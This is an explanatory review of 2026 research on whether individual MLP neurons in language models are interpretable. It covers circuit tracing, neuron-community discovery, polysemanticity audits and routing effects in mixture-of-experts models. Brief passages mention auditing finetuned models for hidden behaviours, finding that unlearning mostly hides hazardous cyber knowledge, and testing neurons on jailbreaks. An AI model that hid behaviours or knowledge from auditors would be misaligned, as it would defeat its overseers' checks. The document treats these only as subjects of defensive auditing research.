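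Agreement is a simple choice between two words. Arora and colleagues also tested neurons on questions that are closer to reasoning, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had traced this question in 2025 with cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write to several later layers. They found separate groups of latents for the state and for its capital, which suggested that the model first works out "Texas" and then "Austin".

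In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, RelP picked out 257 neurons for the Dallas question. Arora and colleagues used automatic descriptions by Choi and colleagues to choose 23 neurons with especially meaningful labels, and sorted these neurons into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups matched those that Lindsey and colleagues had found in a different model with different units.

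Some of the labels fit loosely. One of the two Dallas neurons responds primarily to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un". Choosing 23 neurons out of 257 by their descriptions also makes it easier to find the expected groups, so the more important evidence comes from steering. The researchers multiplied the activations in each group by a number between −4 and 4 and looked at the model's answer. Five of the six groups, all but the "state" group, changed the top answer in a way that fitted their labels. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name a different state's capital.

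They then tested the strongest "say a capital" neuron on 50 questions about different cities. Changing this one neuron's activation switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of them. This is good evidence that a single neuron can have a consistent role across related questions.

Addition gave a similar result. Arora and colleagues ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and, for each final digit, looked for neurons whose contribution to the answer depended on whether the sum ended in that digit. For each of the ten digits, they found at least one neuron that separated these sums well from the rest. As a check, they also searched for neurons that tracked the remainder after dividing by each number from 2 to 9. They found clear cases only for 2 and 5, the two divisors whose remainders depend on the last digit alone.

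The automatic descriptions had missed this role. For example, the description of one neuron for sums ending in 7 refers to years ending in 7 in texts about US presidents or historical timelines. That description alone would have given a reader little reason to look for the neuron in arithmetic.

### What a small circuit leaves out

The 200 neurons explain less than the scores suggest, because mean ablation leaves in place everything the test sentences have in common, including whatever leads the model to predict a verb next. The circuit therefore explains only the choice between the singular and the plural form. The main comparison between neurons and latents is also limited to four kinds of short sentence built from templates. However, measuring before the down projection still had an advantage when Arora and colleagues selected neurons without paired sentences, and when they set the other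 units to zero.

A circuit with few units can still have many connections. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of 80%. They concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily, and propose grouping neurons automatically.

These circuits also cover only part of the model. They consist of MLP neurons and leave the attention layers running normally, though those layers move information about the subject to the position where the model predicts the verb. Attention outputs and the residual stream have no such neurons, so anyone who wants interpretable units there still has to learn them.

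The result also depends on which learned units neurons are compared with. Arora and colleagues used one published set of SAEs for Llama and another for Gemma, and for Gemma, wider SAEs made little difference to circuit size. They did not run transcoders on the same sentences. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoders on ordinary text and found that each did better on some measures.

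Researchers replaced MLP layers in Gemma 3 4B with either a transcoder or the layer's strongest neuron activations for each token. Without correction, the neurons were worse than the transcoders at both reproducing the layer's output and preserving the model's predictions. After the researchers trained a single linear map to adjust the neurons' combined output, the neurons preserved the predictions better than the transcoders did, but still reproduced the layer's output less accurately. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

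In circuits traced for 30 varied prompts with 10 to 100 active units per token, one family of transcoders captured more of the influence on the output than the same number of neurons did, but another family had no such advantage. Transcoder and neuron circuits also overlap. In the last third of the layers, latents that match a single neuron made up at least 40% of the transcoder circuit's nodes for all but one of the transcoders tested.

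### Do the same neurons recur?

A circuit found for one example is more useful if the same neurons have the same role in other examples. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested this on six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10% of neurons with the highest attribution scores. Neurons that appeared in at least half of these sets made up only about 4% of a typical example's set. For circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers, the figure was 78% to 89%, depending on the attribution method.

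The 4% is a better result than it sounds, because it amounts to roughly 900 to 1,400 neurons, several times as many as in the agreement circuits. Each set contains 10% of the model's neurons, which is between 23,000 and 35,000 in these models. Most of the other neurons in each set probably have very small effects and could easily differ from one example to the next. Removing the shared neurons did more damage than removing random ones on most tasks, and it harmed a task far more than removing another task's neurons did. The circuits of heads and layers recurred more often largely because they contained the same MLP layers whatever the task.

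A more serious problem is that RelP and a version of integrated gradients selected largely different neurons for the same task. Only 16% of the neurons selected by either method were in both circuits. If several different sets of neurons can pass as the circuit for a task, finding one of them doesn't establish how the model performs it. Li and Subramani found preliminary signs that circuits made of latents are no more consistent or specific.

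Researchers usually choose the task first and then look for its neurons. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, worked in the opposite direction, using Llama-3.1-8B:

1. For each of 10 million prompts, they recorded the five neurons in each layer with the most influence on the predicted next token.
2. They linked pairs of neurons that appeared together much more often than their separate frequencies would predict.
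3. An algorithm sorted the linked neurons into groups, and the researchers kept groups of up to 128.
4. They tested the groups on another 10 million prompts. Removing a group had to change the prediction substantially, and keeping it while removing the other neurons in the same layers had to preserve the prediction. Removing the whole set, group included, also had to change the prediction, since otherwise those layers wouldn't matter for that prompt.

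A few neurons that are influential on a large share of prompts stayed in place throughout. Li and Subramani made no such exception. Arora and colleagues left out 12 similar neurons when they traced the Dallas question.

One group consists of six neurons in six layers that make words beginning with a vowel more likely after "an". Across 8,000 prompts ending in "an", the model gave its top word an average probability of 0.57. Removing the six neurons changed that probability by 0.42 on average. Keeping the six and four of the always-influential neurons, but removing the other 86,006 neurons in those layers, changed it by only 0.08. Removing any one of the six had almost no effect, because the others compensated. A test that ablates one neuron at a time, like the one Morcos and colleagues used, would have classed all six as unimportant.

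Other groups predict whether "is" or "are" follows "there", close brackets, or copy a file name from earlier in the text. Together, the groups explained at least one layer's contribution to the prediction on 10.3% of the new prompts. Only 3.3% of prompts had a group that accounted for 12 or more layers. The search may have missed some groups, and its size limit ruled out others, so the true figures could be higher. The results show that compact neuron circuits also exist in text that was neither built from templates nor selected for a particular behaviour. It is still unknown whether any small set of neurons would be enough for the other 90% of prompts.

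### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

Most practical uses of interpretability don't require a complete circuit. A company may only want to detect harmful requests, or to push a model towards or away from some behaviour. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether neurons in open models can be used for this without training or labelled examples. Either an AI agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, based on the passages that activate them most, automatic descriptions, and a tool that translates a neuron's output vector into words.

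The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons' output vectors steered a model about as well as trained methods did, but in *AxBench*, latents steered worse than even a simple baseline.

To detect something, a neuron has to activate in the right contexts and stay quiet in others. Steering tests only the neuron's output vector, because the researcher decides when to add it. The gap between the two results suggests that a neuron's output is often clearer than what activates it. This fits the argument in Shone and Dunlap's companion piece that researchers should study a neuron's contribution to the output as well as its triggers. However, successful steering doesn't show that the model normally uses the neuron for the same purpose. The circuit experiments are better evidence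 of that.

Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. This helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model through finetuning. They applied the comparison to models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and found that most of the unlearning methods tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Neurons are convenient for such comparisons because finetuning changes a model's weights but keeps the same set of neurons. A dictionary trained on the original model may no longer fit after finetuning, and the latents of a new dictionary may not match the old ones.

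## How many jobs does a neuron in a current language model have?

A circuit made of a few hundred neurons, like the ones Arora and colleagues found, is easy to understand only if someone can say what each neuron in it does. Three publications from October and November 2026 argue that this is usually possible. Cammarata estimated how many jobs a neuron has in a large open model, Tigges and colleagues traced the causes and effects of neurons' activations, and Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the output. A neuron can have several jobs by one of these measures and only one by another, so the percentages in the three publications aren't directly comparable.

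### An audit of Qwen3-32B

Cammarata's preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of poles have one main job, though many also have related minor jobs. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

These numbers are far higher than in 2023, when OpenAI's project to describe the neurons of GPT-2 found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. The model, the tools and the standard of success have all changed since then, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure how much more interpretable the neurons themselves have become.

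The 90% figure also counts poles, not neurons. Poles are a reasonable unit, but the figure doesn't mean that 90% of neurons do one thing. If 90% of poles have one main job, and a neuron's two poles are independent in this respect, both poles have one main job in only 81% of neurons. Many of those neurons would then have two jobs, one for each pole. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, or about 3.3 million poles, so the 2–4% that nobody understands yet amounts to between 65,000 and 131,000 poles.

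Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on several choices, above all on how far down the range of activations an auditor looks. One neuron responds to Donald Trump and, more weakly, to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to other voyages, steam engines and other technologies of the period. Cammarata thinks weak activations mostly add related things and seldom make a neuron incomprehensible. But an auditor who counts steam engines as a separate job, or closely related idioms in two languages as two jobs, will get a lower percentage than one who doesn't.

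Auditors who agree to ignore weak activations can still choose different cutoffs. Suppose a neuron has activations near 10 on one token in 1,000 and near 1 on many others. An auditor who examines everything above half the maximum sees only the strong activations. One who examines the top 1% of tokens sees ten times as many examples, nine tenths of them weak, and will probably find more jobs. But if a neuron is strongly active on 5% of tokens, the top 1% leaves out four fifths of its strong activations. Cammarata prefers to use each neuron's own range rather than apply one standard to all. That makes sense for understanding a particular neuron, but it makes an overall percentage harder for others to reproduce.

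Some errors make neurons look more mixed than they are. One tool listed several unrelated jobs for the *Titanic* neuron because it used only the text before each activation. In many of these cases, the next word was "boat". Cammarata says that jobs that seem unrelated almost always turn out to have an explanation like this on closer study. In small samples that Cammarata examined more carefully, counting only strong activations, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures. This is an easier standard than having one main job, since a neuron with two related jobs also meets it.

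Cammarata included the percentages mainly because early readers felt lost without a rough number. Cammarata thinks the reason things share a neuron matters more, and that the reason is usually recursive generalization. The group inneratom-ai, which has published a critical study of neuron sparsity, plans to test the 90% figure with its own labelling study.

### Counting modes instead of topics

Tigges and colleagues treat the similarity of the texts that activate a neuron as a secondary question. They mainly ask whether the neuron performs the same function in them. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a component called the router chooses a few of them for each token. The analysis has three stages:

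1. They trace which earlier neurons drove a neuron's activation in a particular text, and which later neurons used its output. Together these form a subcircuit.
2. They identify the function that the neuron performs in each subcircuit.
3. They group similar subcircuits. Each group is one "mode" of the neuron.

Suppose a neuron is active in an article about Denver, a report on ski conditions and a storm warning. In the first two texts, earlier neurons for mountains and cities in Colorado activate it, and later neurons use its output to predict "Colorado". In the third, neurons for bad weather activate it, and later neurons use its output to predict "tornado". The neuron has two modes, although someone sorting the texts by topic might count three jobs. The details here are invented, but Tigges and colleagues describe a real Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode.

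Researchers found that most neurons have either a single mode or one mode that accounts for the overwhelming share of their causal effect. The rest had a small number of important modes. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Modes are a better basis for counting jobs than a person's sense of which topics belong together, because they depend on how the model uses the neuron. But the count still depends on how similar two subcircuits must be to be grouped together. It may also depend on the tracing method. Li and Subramani found that two methods selected largely different neurons for the same task, and the resulting subcircuits could produce different modes.

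Weighting modes by their causal effect also gives rare ones little weight. If one mode accounts for 95% of a neuron's effect and ten others for 0.5% each, the neuron has one dominant mode and eleven in total. A researcher can ignore the other ten when describing what the neuron usually does, but not when looking for a rare, dangerous behaviour, which may depend on one of them.

### Predicting a neuron from its description

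Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons and write a short description of each. They gave the descriptions to another model, the judge, and tested how well it could use them. The tests varied widely in difficulty.

In the easiest test, the judge had to predict whether the neuron would activate in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. A description can be too broad and still pass this test. If a neuron responds only to ski resorts in Colorado, the description "skiing" will pick out its passages almost perfectly, because few random passages mention skiing. The description would do much worse if the alternatives were about skiing in the Alps.

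A judge with 95% accuracy can also raise many false alarms when a neuron is rarely active. Suppose one passage in 100 activates a neuron, and the judge correctly classifies 95% of the passages that activate it and 95% of those that don't. Among 10,000 passages, the judge picks 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron but also 495 of the 9,900 that don't, so only 16% of its picks are correct.

A harder test requires the judge to predict the neuron's activation on each token. Tigges and colleagues first removed the neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then supplied the judge's predicted activations in its place. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the recoverable damage. This test gives credit for a simulated activation only if it improves the model's predictions. The simulation scores that OpenAI and Transluce used could also reward correct guesses about activations that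 don't affect the model's predictions.

The 73% is a share of the most damage that any simulation could undo under the conditions of the test, which can be less than the total damage from removing the neuron. Suppose removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.010, and a simulation could undo at most 0.008 of that. Undoing 73% of 0.008 lowers the loss by 0.0058, which is 58% of the total increase. A crude simulation might also undo a good part of the damage, for example by using the neuron's average activation wherever the description seems to fit, so the 73% is most informative when compared with the score of such a simulation.

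The judge could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A vague description of a neuron would rarely be enough for this, but a description of only one of its triggers could be. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, someone who knew only about the cats could write a passage with more details about cats than any natural text contains.

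A description can therefore score well on all three tests by fitting the strongest activations, even if it misses weaker or rarer ones. Tigges and colleagues likewise report that the more strongly a neuron is active, the more the model depends on it and the more precisely they can describe it.

### John the Ripper and the Gospel of John

A neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the word "John" more likely in two unrelated contexts: text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap point out that the description Choi and colleagues' automatic method gave this neuron doesn't mention John.

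This neuron can serve both contexts because a neuron always adds its activation multiplied by one fixed vector, w. Suppose its activation is −3 for the program and −2 for the Gospel. It then adds −3w in one case and −2w in the other, which both point in the same direction, here towards "John". With those activations, the neuron couldn't promote "John" in one context and "Matthew" in the other.

The inputs don't need to have anything in common. If the residual stream represents password cracking along (1, 0) and the Gospels along (0, 1), an up vector of (−3, −2) has a negative dot product with both, even though the two directions are perpendicular. Either context then produces a negative activation if the gate is open (gate·x is positive). Shone and Dunlap report that this neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so in practice it does little except add "John".

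Neurons like this are useful to a language model because many different contexts lead to the same next word. Whether the neuron has one job or two depends on the definition, because it predicts one word but responds to two unrelated situations. Someone who studied only the text that activates it would conclude that it is polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap therefore studied what neurons contribute, using a tool called the J-lens to express output vectors as words. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This is good evidence against one kind of mixing, in which a neuron's output vector points partly towards each of two unrelated concepts, such as "John" and "volcano". Such a neuron would promote volcanoes whenever it promoted John, and other neurons would have to correct the error.

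But a neuron that never contributes two things at once can still have more than one meaning. It can contribute different things at different times, because its two poles push in opposite directions and because later layers respond to the same addition differently in different contexts. If it never contributes two of them on the same token, it doesn't count towards the 1%. Rare features also seldom occur together. If two features each occur independently on one token in 1,000, both occur on only one token in a million, so a neuron could serve both and almost never need to signal them together.

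The 1% is also a share of cases, not of neurons, so it could mean that one neuron in 100 always mixes concepts or that every neuron does so 1% of the time. A single prediction depends on many neurons, and if 10,000 of them contribute to it, a 1% rate still allows about 100 mixed contributions.

Shone and Dunlap tested two other objections to studying neurons. The first is that a vector might mean something different in each layer, which would prevent researchers from comparing neurons in different layers. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The second objection is that many neurons together store a single fact. They confirmed that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, an arrangement that resembles Barlow's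 college of cardinals.

### How many neurons matter on one token?

Most of these findings concern strong activations, so it matters how much the weak ones affect the model. For each token, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. This doesn't mean that 92.2% of the neurons are unnecessary, because the 320 were chosen anew for every token.

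Some concentration would occur in almost any layer. If activations followed a bell curve, the largest 7.8% of them would account for 38% of the total squared size. A gated neuron multiplies two numbers, which makes extreme values even more common. A fair comparison would therefore use the same number of other directions, not a layer in which every activation is equally large.

A 2.9% rise in loss is also substantial. With the illustrative scaling figures used earlier for sparse autoencoders, a rise from 2.0 to 2.058 is equivalent to losing about two thirds of the training compute. The neurons still compare well with learned units, even though Tigges and colleagues removed activations in every layer. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one autoencoder at a single layer typically reduces a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth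 of the compute.

Particular abilities can be harmed without much change in average loss. Tigges and colleagues discuss how "double-negative" activations can restore reasoning. These occur when gate·x and up·x are both negative, as in the "again" neuron that Gerstner and Schütze examined. SiLU limits their size, so a rule that keeps only the strongest activations tends to remove them.

The 92.2% also leaves out part of each layer. Besides the experts that the router chooses, the model has a shared expert of 512 neurons that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues removed none of its neurons. As inneratom-ai pointed out, counting the shared expert raises the share of neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%, or 832 of 4,608 per layer. When inneratom-ai ranked all of these neurons together, keeping only 12% of them gave the same loss, because many neurons in the shared expert were weak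 enough to remove.

inneratom-ai then measured what share of the neurons other models need if their loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. The study covered 17 dense models (models without experts) and six mixture-of-experts models, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In all four families of dense models, the share fell with size. In Gemma 3, for example, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs on each token is about 20 times higher.

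| Family | Parameters | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The increase doesn't show that neurons in larger models have more jobs, because a larger model has learned more and may use more neurons on each token, each with one clear job. It does mean that fully explaining one prediction requires reading more neuron descriptions, even if every description is perfect. The explanation of a single behaviour can still be small, like the circuit of about 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement.

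A more serious difficulty is that a dense model seems to use many activations outside the range that Tigges and colleagues describe best. They found that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd. By definition, only 6% of a neuron's activations are in that range, so on an average token only 6% of neurons are. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 21.5% of its neurons, so at least 72% of the activations it needs must lie outside that range. A rule that considered the length of each neuron's output vector as well as the size of its activation might need fewer neurons. But unless it needs far fewer, descriptions of the extremes will leave out much of what a dense model uses.

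### What the router contributes

A neuron in an expert may seem to respond to only one kind of input partly because the expert processes only some of the text. Suppose a neuron would respond to Russian words, prices and the names of fruit, but the router sends its expert only Russian text. The neuron's strongest activations will all be on Russian words, so an auditor will describe it as a Russian neuron.

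inneratom-ai tested for this effect in two mixture-of-experts models. The strongest activations of expert neurons fell on unusually few distinct tokens, but only when the group measured them on the tokens that the router sent to those experts. The researchers then sorted the same tokens with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups similar vectors, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective as before. Much of their apparent cleanness therefore came from sorting the tokens into similar groups, which an algorithm that knows nothing about the experts can also do.

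This may not matter to someone who wants to explain a mixture-of-experts model. If the router never sends prices to the Russian neuron, how that neuron would respond to them has no effect on the model. The finding matters more for conclusions about neurons in general, because a dense layer has no router and each neuron processes every token. It is also uncertain whether the finding applies to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, because inneratom-ai hasn't tested that model and notes that its router depends much less on which token it receives.

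Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B doesn't have this problem, because the model is dense. But the estimate comes from a preliminary audit with looser standards than the tests by Tigges and colleagues. Repeating those tests on several dense models would be the most direct way to find out how much of their result depends on routing.

### Text unlike the test text

Researchers can find only the jobs that a neuron performs in the text they examine. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised Goodfire's work but asked which prompts and documents it used. testingthewaters argued that a central purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour nobody has seen yet, so a description should hold in unfamiliar situations. As a standard, testingthewaters proposed that researchers should learn more about what the model will do from an explanation than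 they could from reading the prompt.

The post suggests several kinds of text for further tests. They include:

- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, such as observations from a randomly generated environment with a hidden state
- random words and phrases strung together
- "glitch" tokens, which provoke strange behaviour in some models
- system prompts and the documents that developers use to shape a model's character
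- malicious prompts and jailbreaks, which try to get around a model's safeguards

A prompt that defines a new rule for meaningless symbols is a particularly good test, because no description based on ordinary text can mention that rule. A neuron's description might still apply, for example if the neuron detects that a sequence has repeated. Or the neuron might take on a role that nobody would have predicted from what usually activates it. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that coordinates in BERT seemed to have different meanings in different datasets, which is a reason to check whether a neuron's role changes in such prompts.

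Even within ordinary text, it takes many examples to rule out a rare job. If a researcher examines 1,000 randomly chosen strong activations of a neuron and all of them fit one description, they can be 95% confident that exceptions make up less than 0.3%. But if the neuron is strongly active on one token in 1,000, it is strongly active 10 million times in 10 billion tokens, and almost 30,000 of those could still be exceptions. Exceptions may be much more common in jailbreaks than in a random sample, because people write jailbreaks specifically to make a model behave unusually.

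### How other researchers reacted

Cammarata's essay attracted attention well beyond the field. One researcher called it a major moment in scientific history and another called it the most important AI paper of the year, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review. In the same report, Chris Potts dismissed the essay as little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier.

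Neel Nanda disputes Cammarata's claim that most neurons are readable, IBTimes UK reported. He found the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. Someone could accept Cammarata's percentages and still agree with Nanda about the big picture, because researchers had already described many clear neurons and traced circuits through them.

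Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field, and that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they need not conflict. A short label for a neuron gives little information about how it works together with other neurons. Qwen3-32B has about 1.3 trillion pairs of neurons in different layers, and a complete list of single-neuron descriptions wouldn't show which of those pairs matter for a given behaviour.

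In the interview with MIT Technology Review, Cammarata accepted part of this criticism, saying that some people had taken the claims too far, that the work isn't a full solution, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

Other researchers now have more data to check such claims against. On 9 November 2026, the interpretability platform Neuronpedia announced on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, that it had published 8.6 million neurons from nine models, along with 1.3 million explanations from its community. Even if each explanation covers a different neuron, about 85% of the neurons still have none.
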